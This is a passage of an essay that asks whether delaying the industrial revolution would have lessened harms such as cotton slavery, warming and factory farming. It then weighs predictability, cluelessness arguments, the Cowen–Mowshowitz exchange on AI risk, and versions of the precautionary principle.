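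A simple comparison would prove little, because places that were growing rich anyway might have bought more plantations. The economists therefore looked for differences in slave wealth that came from luck. More captives died on Atlantic voyages lengthened by bad weather, and traders who lost money this way were more likely to leave the business. Places whose trading families had met better weather held more slave wealth in 1833. They also had more cotton mills and a smaller share of workers in farming. Using these results in a model of the whole economy, Heblich and colleagues estimate that slavery raised British income by 3.5 per cent, about a decade of growth at the time. On this evidence slavery sped up industrialisation but was not its main cause. Delaying the machines would not have helped the people on the sugar plantations whose labour had partly paid for those machines.

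American cotton slavery is different because it developed after the machines. According to CCCOnline's open textbook *The Cotton Revolution*, the first American cotton to reach Europe was seven bales imported by a Liverpool firm in November 1785, sixteen years after Arkwright's patent. The United States exported a few thousand bales in 1790 and about 4 million in 1860. By 1830 a million Americans worked in cotton, nearly all of them enslaved, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Cotton and Slavery*, and by 1850 slave plantations grew roughly three-quarters of the cotton that Europe used. The country's enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

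Spinning machines were not responsible for that whole increase. Most of it came from births, and many of those children would have grown up in slavery on tobacco farms even if nobody had wanted cotton. But the cotton boom clearly made enslaved people more valuable to their owners, which gave owners a much stronger reason to resist emancipation. Slaveholders and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older states to the new cotton lands, often separating families for good. An American machine, the cotton gin of 1793, also contributed by making it cheap to remove the seeds from the type of cotton that grew inland.

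American law was a further cause. The machines created the demand for raw cotton, and the law allowed planters to meet it with enslaved labour, though mills could equally well spin cotton picked by free workers. CORE Econ's *Technology and incentives*, a chapter of an economics textbook, separates the question of whether slavery was involved in industrialisation, which it plainly was, from whether industrialisation needed it. After emancipation, American growers took about fifteen years to bring the harvest back above its 1860 level, mostly with sharecroppers and small farmers. Abolishing slavery would have removed the harm and left the mills running, though cotton would have been more expensive for a time.

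A slower start had a better chance of preventing this harm than any other considered here. Opposition to slavery was growing for reasons that had little to do with cotton spinning. Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, every northern state had followed by 1804, and Britain ended its slave trade in 1807. If the demand for cotton had arrived twenty or thirty years later, slavery might have been weaker by then and the movement against it stronger. Even if slavery had still ended in 1865, fewer people would have spent their lives in the cotton fields.

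A slowdown could also have prolonged slavery. Sugar planters had profited from slavery for more than a century without spinning mills, and southern planters could have gone on with tobacco, rice and sugar. The North won the Civil War partly because it had more factories and railways, which a general slowdown would have delayed. Nobody can settle which effect would have been larger. But the example does show that delay prevents a harm only if something else, in this case the antislavery movement, makes progress in the meantime without depending on the technology.

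### The decline of Indian textiles

In the early eighteenth century India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth, and British manufacturers feared the competition so much that Parliament banned most printed calicoes in 1721. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India produced about 25 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than 3 per cent in 1880. Most of that fall reflects growth elsewhere, but India's manufacturing per person also fell, from 7 in 1750 to 3 in 1860 on Bairoch's index, where Britain in 1900 is 100. These figures are rough, but they suggest that Indian industry shrank relative to India's population as well as to British industry.

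British machines were one of several causes of the decline of India's cotton industry. Some economic historians trace the early decline to the break-up of the Mughal empire and to droughts, which raised the price of grain and therefore the wages weavers needed. The machines had their greatest effect after about 1810, when factory yarn and cloth became cheap enough to undersell Indian goods in India. British policy made the losses worse. Britain had protected its own cotton industry while that industry was weak, but as India's ruler it did not let Indians do the same.

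Spinners in Bengal were harmed much as handloom weavers in Lancashire were, but they had less chance of finding work in a new mill nearby. Indian buyers gained from cheaper cloth, and Indian weavers who switched to imported yarn could survive longer than the spinners. These buyers and weavers were among the foreign customers who received part of the benefit when British export prices fell.

Delay would probably have only postponed most of this harm, and a different trade policy would have helped more. Hand spinners in India, as everywhere else, would have lost to spinning machines whenever the machines arrived. An extra generation would have helped only if Indians had used it to gain control of their tariffs or build mills, which seems unlikely because the East India Company was extending its rule over the subcontinent.

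### Warming

Industry's causal role is easier to establish for carbon emissions than for any of the other harms, because the problem did not exist in even a smaller form before industrialization. The atmosphere held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the mid-1700s and about 410 in 2019, according to the Economics Observatory, after people had emitted some 1.5 trillion tons of the gas.

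Yet the British industrial revolution itself added very little. According to Hanlon, British coal consumption averaged 65 million tons a year between 1852 and 1862. Burning a ton of coal releases roughly 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide. Even if Britain had burned coal at that rate from 1760 to 1860, it would have emitted about 16 billion tons, or 1 per cent of the total, and for most of that century it burned far less. The warming comes from the later spread of fossil fuels to the rest of the world. The United States is responsible for about 25 per cent of emissions and Europe for 22 per cent.

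Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the eventual warming depends mainly on how much fuel people burn in total and only slightly on when they begin. Starting twenty years later would have had some benefit, because the old climate would have lasted twenty years longer. But it would have reduced the total only if people had then burned coal for fewer years before moving to clean energy. Solar cells and nuclear reactors came out of the science and manufacturing that coal had helped to build, so they would probably have come late as well. The delay that would have limited warming was a slower spread of coal in the twentieth century, after alternatives existed.

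### War and nuclear weapons

The First World War killed about 9 million soldiers, and the Second killed more than 60 million people. Railways, steel and chemical plants made it possible to keep armies of millions in the field for years. But wars fought without them had also killed vast numbers of people. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a quarter of the population of Germany, and the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, probably killed more than 20 million people, mostly through famine and disease. Industry increased the scale of war, but it is uncertain by how much, because nobody knows how many wars the twentieth century would have had without industry.

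Nuclear weapons differ in kind from earlier weapons. No army of 1750 could have destroyed a city in seconds, as single bombs did at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, where between 110,000 and 210,000 people died. A nuclear war could do far more harm, but the expected harm depends on the chance of such a war, which cannot be determined from historical records.

A delay would have postponed these weapons, and it might have changed who got them first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, nine months before the war in Europe began. Germany might have had time to build a bomb if they had discovered it five years earlier, and the war might have ended before anyone built one if they had discovered it five years later. A slowdown in the 1780s would have shifted the timing of both the physics and the politics, by different and unknowable amounts, so there is no reason to expect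 that it would have led to a safer order of events.

### Farmed animals

Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, and most of those spend their lives in crowded sheds. People kept and killed animals long before industry, often cruelly, but they could not keep thousands of birds in one building until the twentieth century, when vitamins in the feed replaced sunlight and antibiotics held back disease. Cheap grain, refrigeration and growing cities also drove the increase.

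The spinning jenny is therefore connected to factory farming, but only through many people's separate choices, and governments could have banned the worst practices at any point without giving up factories. Whether delay would have reduced the total harm depends on what eventually ends these practices, if anything does. If they end because moral concern for animals grows independently of industrialization, as opposition to slavery seems to have done, a later start would mean fewer years of factory farming. If they end only when laboratories can make meat more cheaply than farms can, a later start would also mean a later end, and delay would save hardly any animals.

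### Whose losses count

British national income is a poor guide to harms to people elsewhere and later, because it counts some of the worst harms as gains. In the model of Heblich and colleagues, slavery increased the income of British capitalists by 11 per cent and the welfare of British workers by 3 per cent. Those figures exclude the enslaved people. On the same estimates, Britain without slavery would have reached its 1833 income about ten years later. Anyone who counts the enslaved equally would consider that delay a small loss. A slower industrial revolution would have been worth having in this case, but the gain would have come from ending slavery, not from the slower growth.

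Counting animals changes the total even more. About 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, or three for every person. If a chicken's suffering counts for a hundredth of a person's, keeping all of them in miserable conditions would be as bad as making 250 million people miserable, year after year. That would outweigh nearly everything that happened in the British mill towns. People who give a chicken's suffering no weight can leave it out, and more evidence about the industrial revolution would not settle this disagreement.

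A wider count that includes the Bengali spinners who lost their living should also include gains, such as the Bengali children who later survived. Average life expectancy across the world was about 30 years in 1800 and is now over 70, partly because of medicine, sanitation and food supplies that industrial economies made possible. If people abroad and in the future count fully, it is easy to accept that the technology did great harm, but harder to show that reducing the harm was worth postponing the benefits.

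## Whether unpredictable effects count against a technology

The argument for delay assumes that people could not predict the harms of industrialisation well enough to prevent them one by one, and that this unpredictability is a reason for restraint. The first assumption can be tested against what people wrote at the time. They foresaw some harms decades ahead, misjudged others badly, and did not foresee several of the largest at all.

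### What contemporaries predicted

Textile workers expected from the beginning that machines would take their work. In 1768 a crowd of spinners broke into James Hargreaves's house in Lancashire and smashed his jennies. Most economists thought such fears mistaken. David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of his day, shared this view until 1821, when he added a chapter on machinery to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and admitted in it that he had been wrong.

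Ricardo showed how a machine could put workers out of work while its owner lost nothing. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. That half builds a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produces £7,500 of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for the next year's wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people, though he is as rich as before. He concluded that the workers' complaint against machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

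Even so, Ricardo opposed discouraging machines. He argued that inventions arrive gradually, so they mostly absorb new savings and take little from existing wages. Cheaper goods would let owners save more, and those savings would in time employ everyone again. If Britain held machines back, its capital would go abroad and employ no British workers. His argument about savings is close to Allen's 2009 account of the pause in wage growth, in which profits eventually paid for the capital that workers needed. But Ricardo wrote sixteen years after handloom weavers' pay had peaked, so he was partly describing what had already happened. Other economists were more hopeful. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior allowed only two cases in which machinery could lower general wages: Ricardo's, and that of a machine that used up more of the goods workers consume than it produced, as a farm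 horse might eat grain that had fed labourers.

Some critics saw real problems but drew the wrong conclusions. The Swiss economist Sismondi warned in 1819 that machines and competition would produce more goods than badly paid workers could buy. Slumps did follow, but each ended, and in the long run workers could buy far more. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outrun food and hold wages near subsistence. His argument describes earlier English history fairly well, and population growth did push wages down in his lifetime, but he did not foresee how quickly technology would raise the demand for labour. Engels described the smoke, crowding and disease of Manchester in 1845 and predicted an imminent revolution. Wages were starting to rise at about that time, and in 1892 Engels attributed the prediction to youthful ardour.

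The most careful forecast of the period concerned coal. According to *From Jevons's Coal to Hubbert's Pimple*, a mineral surveyor named John Williams asked in 1789 what would happen to British industry when the coal ran out, but few people took notice. The debate was decades old by 1865, according to The Victorian Web. That year the economist William Stanley Jevons quantified the problem. British coal use was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961, and over 110 years Britain would need more coal than geologists thought it could reach, so the growth had to stop. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons predicted that deeper mines would make coal so expensive that Britain would lose its lead over countries with cheaper supplies, though fuel would "never be positively wanting". He was asking whether Britain should slow down,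 because he thought it had to choose between "brief greatness", in the words that Futuribles quotes, and a longer, more modest prosperity.

The growth did stop, but without the crisis that Jevons feared. British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, and the last deep mine closed in 2015 with plenty of coal still underneath it. Jevons did not know about the world's great oilfields, as the blog Points of Inflection (2012) observes, although global fossil fuel use kept growing at roughly his 3.5 per cent until the 1970s. He had thought about substitutes. In a passage that *Jevons on coal* reproduces, he called it "just possible" that people would some day collect sunbeams, but added that this would destroy Britain's advantage anyway. He was right that Britain's lead would not last, since American coal output passed Britain's around 1900.

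None of these writers worried about what burning coal would do to the climate. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first calculation of this effect in 1896, building on work by the physicists Fourier and Tyndall. *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* was mainly an attempt to explain past changes in climate, such as ice ages. Arrhenius estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius, about twice the present best estimate. He expected a doubling to take thousands of years, and later wrote that the warmth would be welcome in cold countries. The Zinn Education Project reprints a 1902 notice from an Alabama newspaper predicting that coal would bake the earth in "a few cycles of 10,000 years".

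Forecasts of the benefits were just as uneven. Ricardo and nearly everyone else expected cheaper goods. In the 1790s the French philosopher Condorcet expected progress in medicine to lengthen life greatly, and Malthus wrote partly to refute him. The historian Thomas Macaulay suggested in 1830 that by 1930 Britain would have fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his time. He also suggested that every home would have machines of kinds not yet discovered, and added that many people would think these predictions insane. The manufacturer and politician Richard Cobden promised in 1846 that free trade would bring lasting peace.

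| | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Hand workers losing their trades; coal smoke | Cheaper goods; higher living standards; longer lives |
| Foreseen wrongly | Revolution in England; population outrunning food; ruinously expensive coal; warming, but only over thousands of years | Lasting peace through trade |
| Missed | The growth of cotton slavery; nuclear weapons; factory farming | Electric power; antibiotics; artificial fertiliser |

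This list makes prediction look easier than it was, because in hindsight we can pick out the people who were right. Few readers in 1830 had a good reason to believe Macaulay over Malthus. The British government took Jevons seriously enough to set up the inquiry that reported in 1871 on the amount of coal that industry wasted. A minister who acted on every confident warning would have prepared for famine and revolution as well as smoke.

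However, Britain was slow to act even on harms that people predicted correctly. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers in 1808, while their pay was visibly falling. The obstacle was the weavers' lack of political power, so the premise about prediction fails for harms of this kind. It holds much better for harms that reached other continents or later centuries.

### The Collingridge dilemma, tested on coal

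In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described why societies struggle to control what they invent. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are obvious, but control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace the later difficulty largely to entrenchment, as firms, jobs, habits and experts with a stake in the technology grow up around it. Forecasts can entrench a technology further. If planners expect demand for energy to rise and build power stations just in case, the plentiful supply encourages people to use more, and the forecast comes true.

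Coal smoke does not fit the dilemma well, because people knew about the harm for almost three centuries before they controlled it. John Evelyn complained about it in 1661, when London was one of the few places that burned much coal, and Parliament passed an effective Clean Air Act only in 1956. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that such early knowledge is common because a new machine often does damage by giving off a pollutant or using up a material whose effects people already understand. Someone who had never seen a steam engine could have predicted that ten thousand coal fires would make a town filthy.

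Carbon dioxide fits much better, because no one knew how it would cause harm. No chemist in 1780 could have calculated the warming. By the time Arrhenius did, Britain was mining nearly 200 million tons of coal a year and had built its cities around it. The growth of cotton slavery in places like Mississippi was hard to foresee because it depended on the choices of planters and legislators, which no one could have inferred from a spinning machine. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists harms that depend on such choices among the hardest to manage.

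Entrenchment is also less permanent than the dilemma implies. Coal produced about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after September 2024. Cheap gas and wind power made that possible, but the carbon already in the air stayed there.

Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted societies to keep inventing but to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. That favours many small units over a few enormous ones, and low fixed costs over high ones. By this standard a workshop steam engine is fairly safe, because its owner can scrap it. A railway network is riskier, because a country that has laid out its towns along the lines cannot easily undo that. Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge never said who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get a say, so it is unclear whether the spinners of Bengal would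 have had one.

The dilemma is therefore a reason to keep a young technology adjustable. It supports delay only if people learn something while they wait. A country that banned steam engines for twenty years without studying them would understand their effects no better at the end of the ban.

### Lenman's argument from unforeseeable consequences

Some effects of a technology can't be foreseen, however carefully a society studies it. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that unforeseeable effects make up nearly all the effects of many ordinary acts. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) gives the argument in steps, beginning with acts that affect who is born. A new cotton mill, for example, changes who moves where and who marries whom,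 and even couples who would have married anyway conceive at different moments and so have different children. Those children do things that nobody else would have done, and have descendants of their own. Within a few generations, the foreseeable effects of the mill are a tiny fraction of the total.

If the rightness of an act depends on all its actual consequences, then hardly anyone can know whether they acted rightly. Lenman argued that the Holocaust changed who was born across much of the world, so a consequentialist could not tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since everyone can tell that he did, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

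Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that the remote effects of an act neither fade with time nor cancel out. They grow, because the act affects the existence of more people in each generation. Random good and bad effects also leave a net total that tends to move further from zero as they accumulate. Suppose each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal chances. The total will on average be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000, because the average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. With 10,000 effects, a foreseeable benefit of 5 units is small by comparison, and the act with the better foreseeable effects is only slightly more likely than not to be the better one.

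Unpredictable effects cancel in expectation, which is what matters to someone who has to choose. Building a mill might lead, through a chain of chance meetings, to a murderous dictator in 1930. Not building it might do the same through an exactly parallel chain, and nobody has any reason to think either chain is more likely. If each has probability p and the dictator would do harm D, the expected harm is pD either way. The choice can therefore depend on effects that people can foresee, such as the price of yarn.

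This reply relies on a principle of indifference, a rule that people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to expect one than another. Lenman rejects it, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. Someone guessing the colour of the next book a friend will take from a shelf could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", which gives red a probability of a half, or into ten colours, which gives it a tenth. Greaves answers that some narrower version must be right, because doctors and statisticians use such reasoning all the time, and that it clearly applies to exactly parallel stories. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), the philosopher Elinor Mason doubts that anyone can defend the principle independently, but thinks that no one can make practical decisions without it.

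Lenman's image of the drop and the ocean is also less damaging than it sounds. A reply on the EA Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, points out that ordinary judgements of expected value still hold when there are high stakes we can't see. Saving a child from a mill fire is worth just as much even if the rescue also changes who will be alive in 1950.

### Reasons on both sides that nobody can weigh

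Greaves thinks another kind of ignorance is harder to deal with. Sometimes there are particular reasons to expect an act's remote effects to be good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. She distinguishes these complex cases from simple ones like the dictator in 1930, and counts large government decisions as complex.

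The decision whether to slow industrialisation would have been a complex case. A thoughtful minister could have expected greater wealth to pay for science and medicine, but also for larger armies. Even with more knowledge of both, he would still not have known how to compare them.

Some philosophers represent this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that postponing a technology by twenty years would certainly reduce welfare by 10 units, but might prevent a disaster that would reduce it by 100. If p is the chance that waiting prevents the disaster, the expected gain from waiting is 100p − 10, so waiting is worthwhile when p is above 10 per cent. If the evidence fits any figure from 2 to 30 per cent, the expected result of waiting ranges from a loss of 8 units to a gain of 20.

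This is different from a tie, where a small improvement to one option would make it the better choice. Here, if waiting causes a loss of 9 units instead of 10, the break-even point only falls to 9 per cent, which is still well inside the range.

Greaves compares three rules for choosing in such a case. A liberal rule permits an option unless some alternative is better under every probability in the range, so it permits both waiting and going ahead. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better under any of them, so it permits neither. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether waiting is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable, but none of the three rules settles the minister's choice.

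One commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, another EA Forum thread, argues that rational people should have a definite probability. But how they choose it can decide the answer. The midpoint between 2 and 30 per cent is 16 per cent, which favours waiting by 6 units. The geometric mean is about 7.7 per cent, which favours going ahead by 2.3.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, argues that it is real and sketches a version that doesn't require ranges of probability. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, which would make cluelessness worse than Greaves believes. Greaves also suggests that it may be less serious than it seems, because people choosing a job or deciding whether to have a child also face reasons on both sides that nobody can weigh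 exactly, and most learn to live with that.

### Whether ignorance favours delay or speed

Being unable to predict where a technology will lead is not by itself a reason to delay it or to go ahead, because delay has unforeseeable effects too. Postponing the mills would have changed who was born as thoroughly as building them did. A later cotton boom might also have met a stronger antislavery movement, and a later discovery of nuclear fission might have come in a safer decade or a more dangerous one.

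In 1780, Britain's future without new machines was also uncertain, which weakens the argument that delay at least preserves a familiar state of affairs. The population had begun to grow faster than the old economy could absorb without a fall in wages, and Crafts and Mills's estimates suggest that the outcome would have been bad.

A better argument for caution is that forecasters are more likely to miss a technology's harms than its benefits. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a pattern in which people expect the benefits of an innovation and soon enjoy them, while the harms tend to be unexpected, slow and spread over everyone. Inventors search hard for uses of a machine because they profit from finding them, but hardly anyone in 1780 was paid to find out whom it would hurt. If this pattern holds, the effects that forecasters miss will be worse on average than the ones they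 predict, and a minister should discount a promoter's estimate before acting on it.

The pattern of harmful surprises probably describes the early years of an innovation best. Over two centuries, industrialisation also brought enormous benefits that nobody foresaw in 1780, such as artificial fertiliser, which now helps to feed billions of people. Its history therefore gives little support to a general rule that unforeseen effects are bad. Someone who still favours restraint could argue that the worst outcomes deserve extra weight even when nobody knows their probability, which is one idea behind the precautionary principle.

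### Cowen's argument and the replies

The economist Tyler Cowen draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he observes that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. The press helped to spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler as well as modern science, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. In his view, nobody can foresee the long-run results of AI either, so the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He also suspects that long discussion makes people too gloomy, because destruction is easier to describe than how a society will hold together. He says that staying put is not an option anyway, because the calm of recent decades is ending.

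Cowen overstates the history a little, since Macaulay got a good deal right. But a more formal argument supports Cowen. The philosopher Karl Popper reasoned that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on what people will discover, and nobody can know that in advance. The blogger vmasrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, uses this against people who try to plan for the very distant future. Popper did allow conditional predictions, of the form "if this happens, that will follow". vmasrani adds that long-range predictions can safely rely on laws of nature, which always hold, but not on trends, which can stop.

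Forecasts about coal were more accurate when they relied on a physical law than when they extended a trend. Jevons extended a trend in the demand for coal, which ended when people found other fuels. His figure for 1961 was more than ten times what Britain mined that year. Arrhenius used both methods. He calculated from physics that doubling carbon dioxide would bring several degrees of warming, and he was within a factor of about two. His guess about when it would happen assumed that people would keep burning coal at the rate of the 1890s, and it was wrong by a factor of ten or more.

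The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Cowen point by point. He agrees that printing, steam engines and almost every other past invention were worth having, but makes an exception for machines more intelligent than people. One of his objections, however, applies to any technology. A broad outcome can be likely even when each detailed version of it is unlikely. If there are a hundred possible futures, each with a 1 per cent chance, and forty of them are disastrous, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks that someone early in the industrial revolution could have predicted, without knowing any of the details, that industrial powers would dominate the globe and destroy much that they did not value.

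Cowen expected critics to ask whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He answered that everyone is about to take off anyway. Mowshowitz replied that this would be a reason to work on air safety first. The blogger Scott Alexander named the inference from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine" the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Cowen does seem to make this inference, since he expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which he couldn't know if those effects were radically uncertain.

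People who can't predict a technology's distant effects can still know a lot about its near ones. No engineer in 1800 could have described the world that steam would create, but James Watt could see that high-pressure boilers might burst, and he opposed them. He also had other motives, since his own firm sold low-pressure engines. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. Trevithick went on building them, but he added a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low.

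## The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious threats before anyone has proved they are real. It is the best-known attempt to turn uncertainty about harm into a reason for restraint, as the third premise of the argument for delay requires. The principle grew out of environmental policy, and West Germany used a forerunner in the mid-1970s. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, notes that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and acted too late to prevent much of the damage.

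Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what people should then do. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls these three parts a "tripod" and treats all of them as adjustable. Official texts set them very differently.

| Text | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Possible adverse effects on nature | Nobody fully understands the effects | Do not proceed |
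| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective protection |
| First European Seas at Risk Conference | A serious enough worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |

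Under the Rio wording, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off measures that are worth their cost when damage could be serious or irreversible. A government may still put them off for other reasons. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this, though he grants that it needs saying. In a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain.

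The Wingspread Statement, which came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further by requiring people who want to do something new to show first that it is safe. How much further depends on the standard of proof. Critics often take it to demand absolute certainty, which nobody could provide, but its defenders usually have some lower threshold in mind. Defenders also argue that the requirement makes manufacturers investigate their products, whereas a manufacturer who may sell a product until someone else proves it harmful has a good reason not to.

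### An adviser in 1780

Suppose that in 1780 a British minister asks an adviser whether to forbid machine spinning for twenty years. None of these rules existed then, and most concern health and the environment rather than jobs. But a family that loses its income may go hungry, so the rules can plausibly be extended to this case.

The adviser knows that hand spinning employs hundreds of thousands of women and children, and that crowds in Lancashire wrecked spinning machines in the autumn of 1779, including those in one of Arkwright's mills. He also lives in a country where about one infant in six dies before its first birthday, and where a bad harvest can leave a labourer unable to afford bread.

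If he follows the Rio wording, he can't dismiss the spinners' fears just because nobody has proved them. He should recommend any protection worth its cost, perhaps extra poor relief in the spinning parishes, but he has no reason yet to recommend a ban.

Under the Wingspread wording, Arkwright would have had to show that his mills would not ruin the spinners. That would have given him a reason to find out what became of women who lost their work. But he could not have learned from a small trial what would happen once mills had spread across the country, so a demanding standard of proof would have amounted to a ban.

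### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that strong versions of the principle cannot guide anyone, because they rule out caution along with everything else. His argument runs as follows:

1. Under a strong version, nobody may take a step that might seriously harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and avoiding the step is expensive.
2. Forbidding or delaying an activity is also a step, and so is leaving it alone.
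3. In the cases that people argue about, every available step might do serious harm of this kind.
4. A strong version therefore rules out every available step, including delay.
5. A rule that excludes every option cannot help anyone to choose.

The third premise needs the most support, and Sunstein offers several arguments for it. Precaution can withhold benefits, as when slow testing keeps a good medicine from people who need it. It can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and strict limits on arsenic in tap water may close small water companies and send their customers to private wells that contain more arsenic. Finally, precaution costs money, and poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein cites one estimate that regulation causes a death for every $7.25 million it costs, so a $200 million rule would kill about 28 people. He does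 not vouch for the figure, but his argument requires only that such deaths are possible, since a strong version of the precautionary principle tells people to act on speculative evidence.

The adviser of 1780 has the same difficulty. If he allows the machines, spinners may lose their living and their children may go hungry. If he forbids them, poor families may go without warmer clothes and better-paid work, and some may not survive the next bad harvest. He can't prove either claim, but the first premise doesn't require proof.

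Some defenders of the principle would ignore any danger below a minimum standard of evidence. Steel replies that the contradiction remains whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet that standard. Others argue that a government's duty not to do harm outweighs its duty to do good. But regulation is also a government action, as Steel points out, so a minister who forbids the spinning jenny is responsible for the harm that follows.

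The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a better answer, that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle few people hold. Most formulations mention severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of waiting are seldom equal. This is fair, but defenders of the principle must still say when the dangers on one side should decide the matter.

### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner begins with maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a table to show why nobody should apply this rule to every decision. The table's numbers, in units of welfare, can represent the adviser's choice.

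| | Spinners could find other work | Spinners could not |
|---|---|---|
| Delay machine spinning | 7 | 6 |
| Go ahead | 15 | 5 |

Maximin favours delay, because 6 is better than 5, and would do so even if the adviser were 99 per cent sure that the spinners could find other work. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best one available in the same circumstances and selects the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Delay could fall short by 8 units and going ahead by only 1, so this rule favours going ahead. Some writers have identified the precautionary principle with maximin, and others with minimax regret.

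Gardiner's solution, published in 2006, is to use maximin only where four conditions hold, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. People care little about what they might gain above the minimum that caution guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The premium is a small expense for a householder, but a fire without insurance could ruin him. Where the conditions hold, Sunstein's objection fails because caution requires little sacrifice and the alternative could be a catastrophe.

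The adviser can accept the first and last conditions. Nobody in 1780 could say how likely the spinners were to find other work, and the riots showed that their fears were realistic. He might accept the third as well, although parishes had a legal duty to support the destitute.

The second condition is much harder to meet in a poor society. A comfortable family can do without a cheaper shirt, but a labourer's family that spent most of its income on food cared a great deal about even a small gain, which in a bad year might decide whether a child lived. The minimum that delay guaranteed was life as it was in 1780, and Gardiner's rule makes sense only if that minimum is acceptable.

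Gardiner's condition concerns what people stood to gain when they chose. Wages hardly rose for decades, so the first generation might have lost little by waiting, but the adviser could not have known that. Whether the condition was met also depends on whose gains the adviser considers. A landowner in Parliament could easily do without cheaper cloth and might have thought the condition met. So might a hand spinner, for whom the machines mostly meant ruin. A farm labourer with no spinning income to lose would probably have disagreed with both.

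Gardiner's rule therefore does not settle whether the adviser should delay or go ahead. Steel thinks this weakness is general, because the rule's conditions pick out easy choices on which many decision rules agree, and so offer little help with hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, using the varied ways navigators guard against danger to argue that no single rule can capture what precaution is.

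Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule that does cover the harder cases, if the adviser can estimate a probability. It gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. Let p be the chance that the spinners could find other work. An adviser who maximises expected welfare assigns delay a value of 6 + p and going ahead a value of 5 + 10p, so he goes ahead if p is above one in nine. A cautious adviser might replace p with p², which gives the better outcome less weight. He compares 6 + p² with 5 + 10p² and goes ahead only if p is above one in three.

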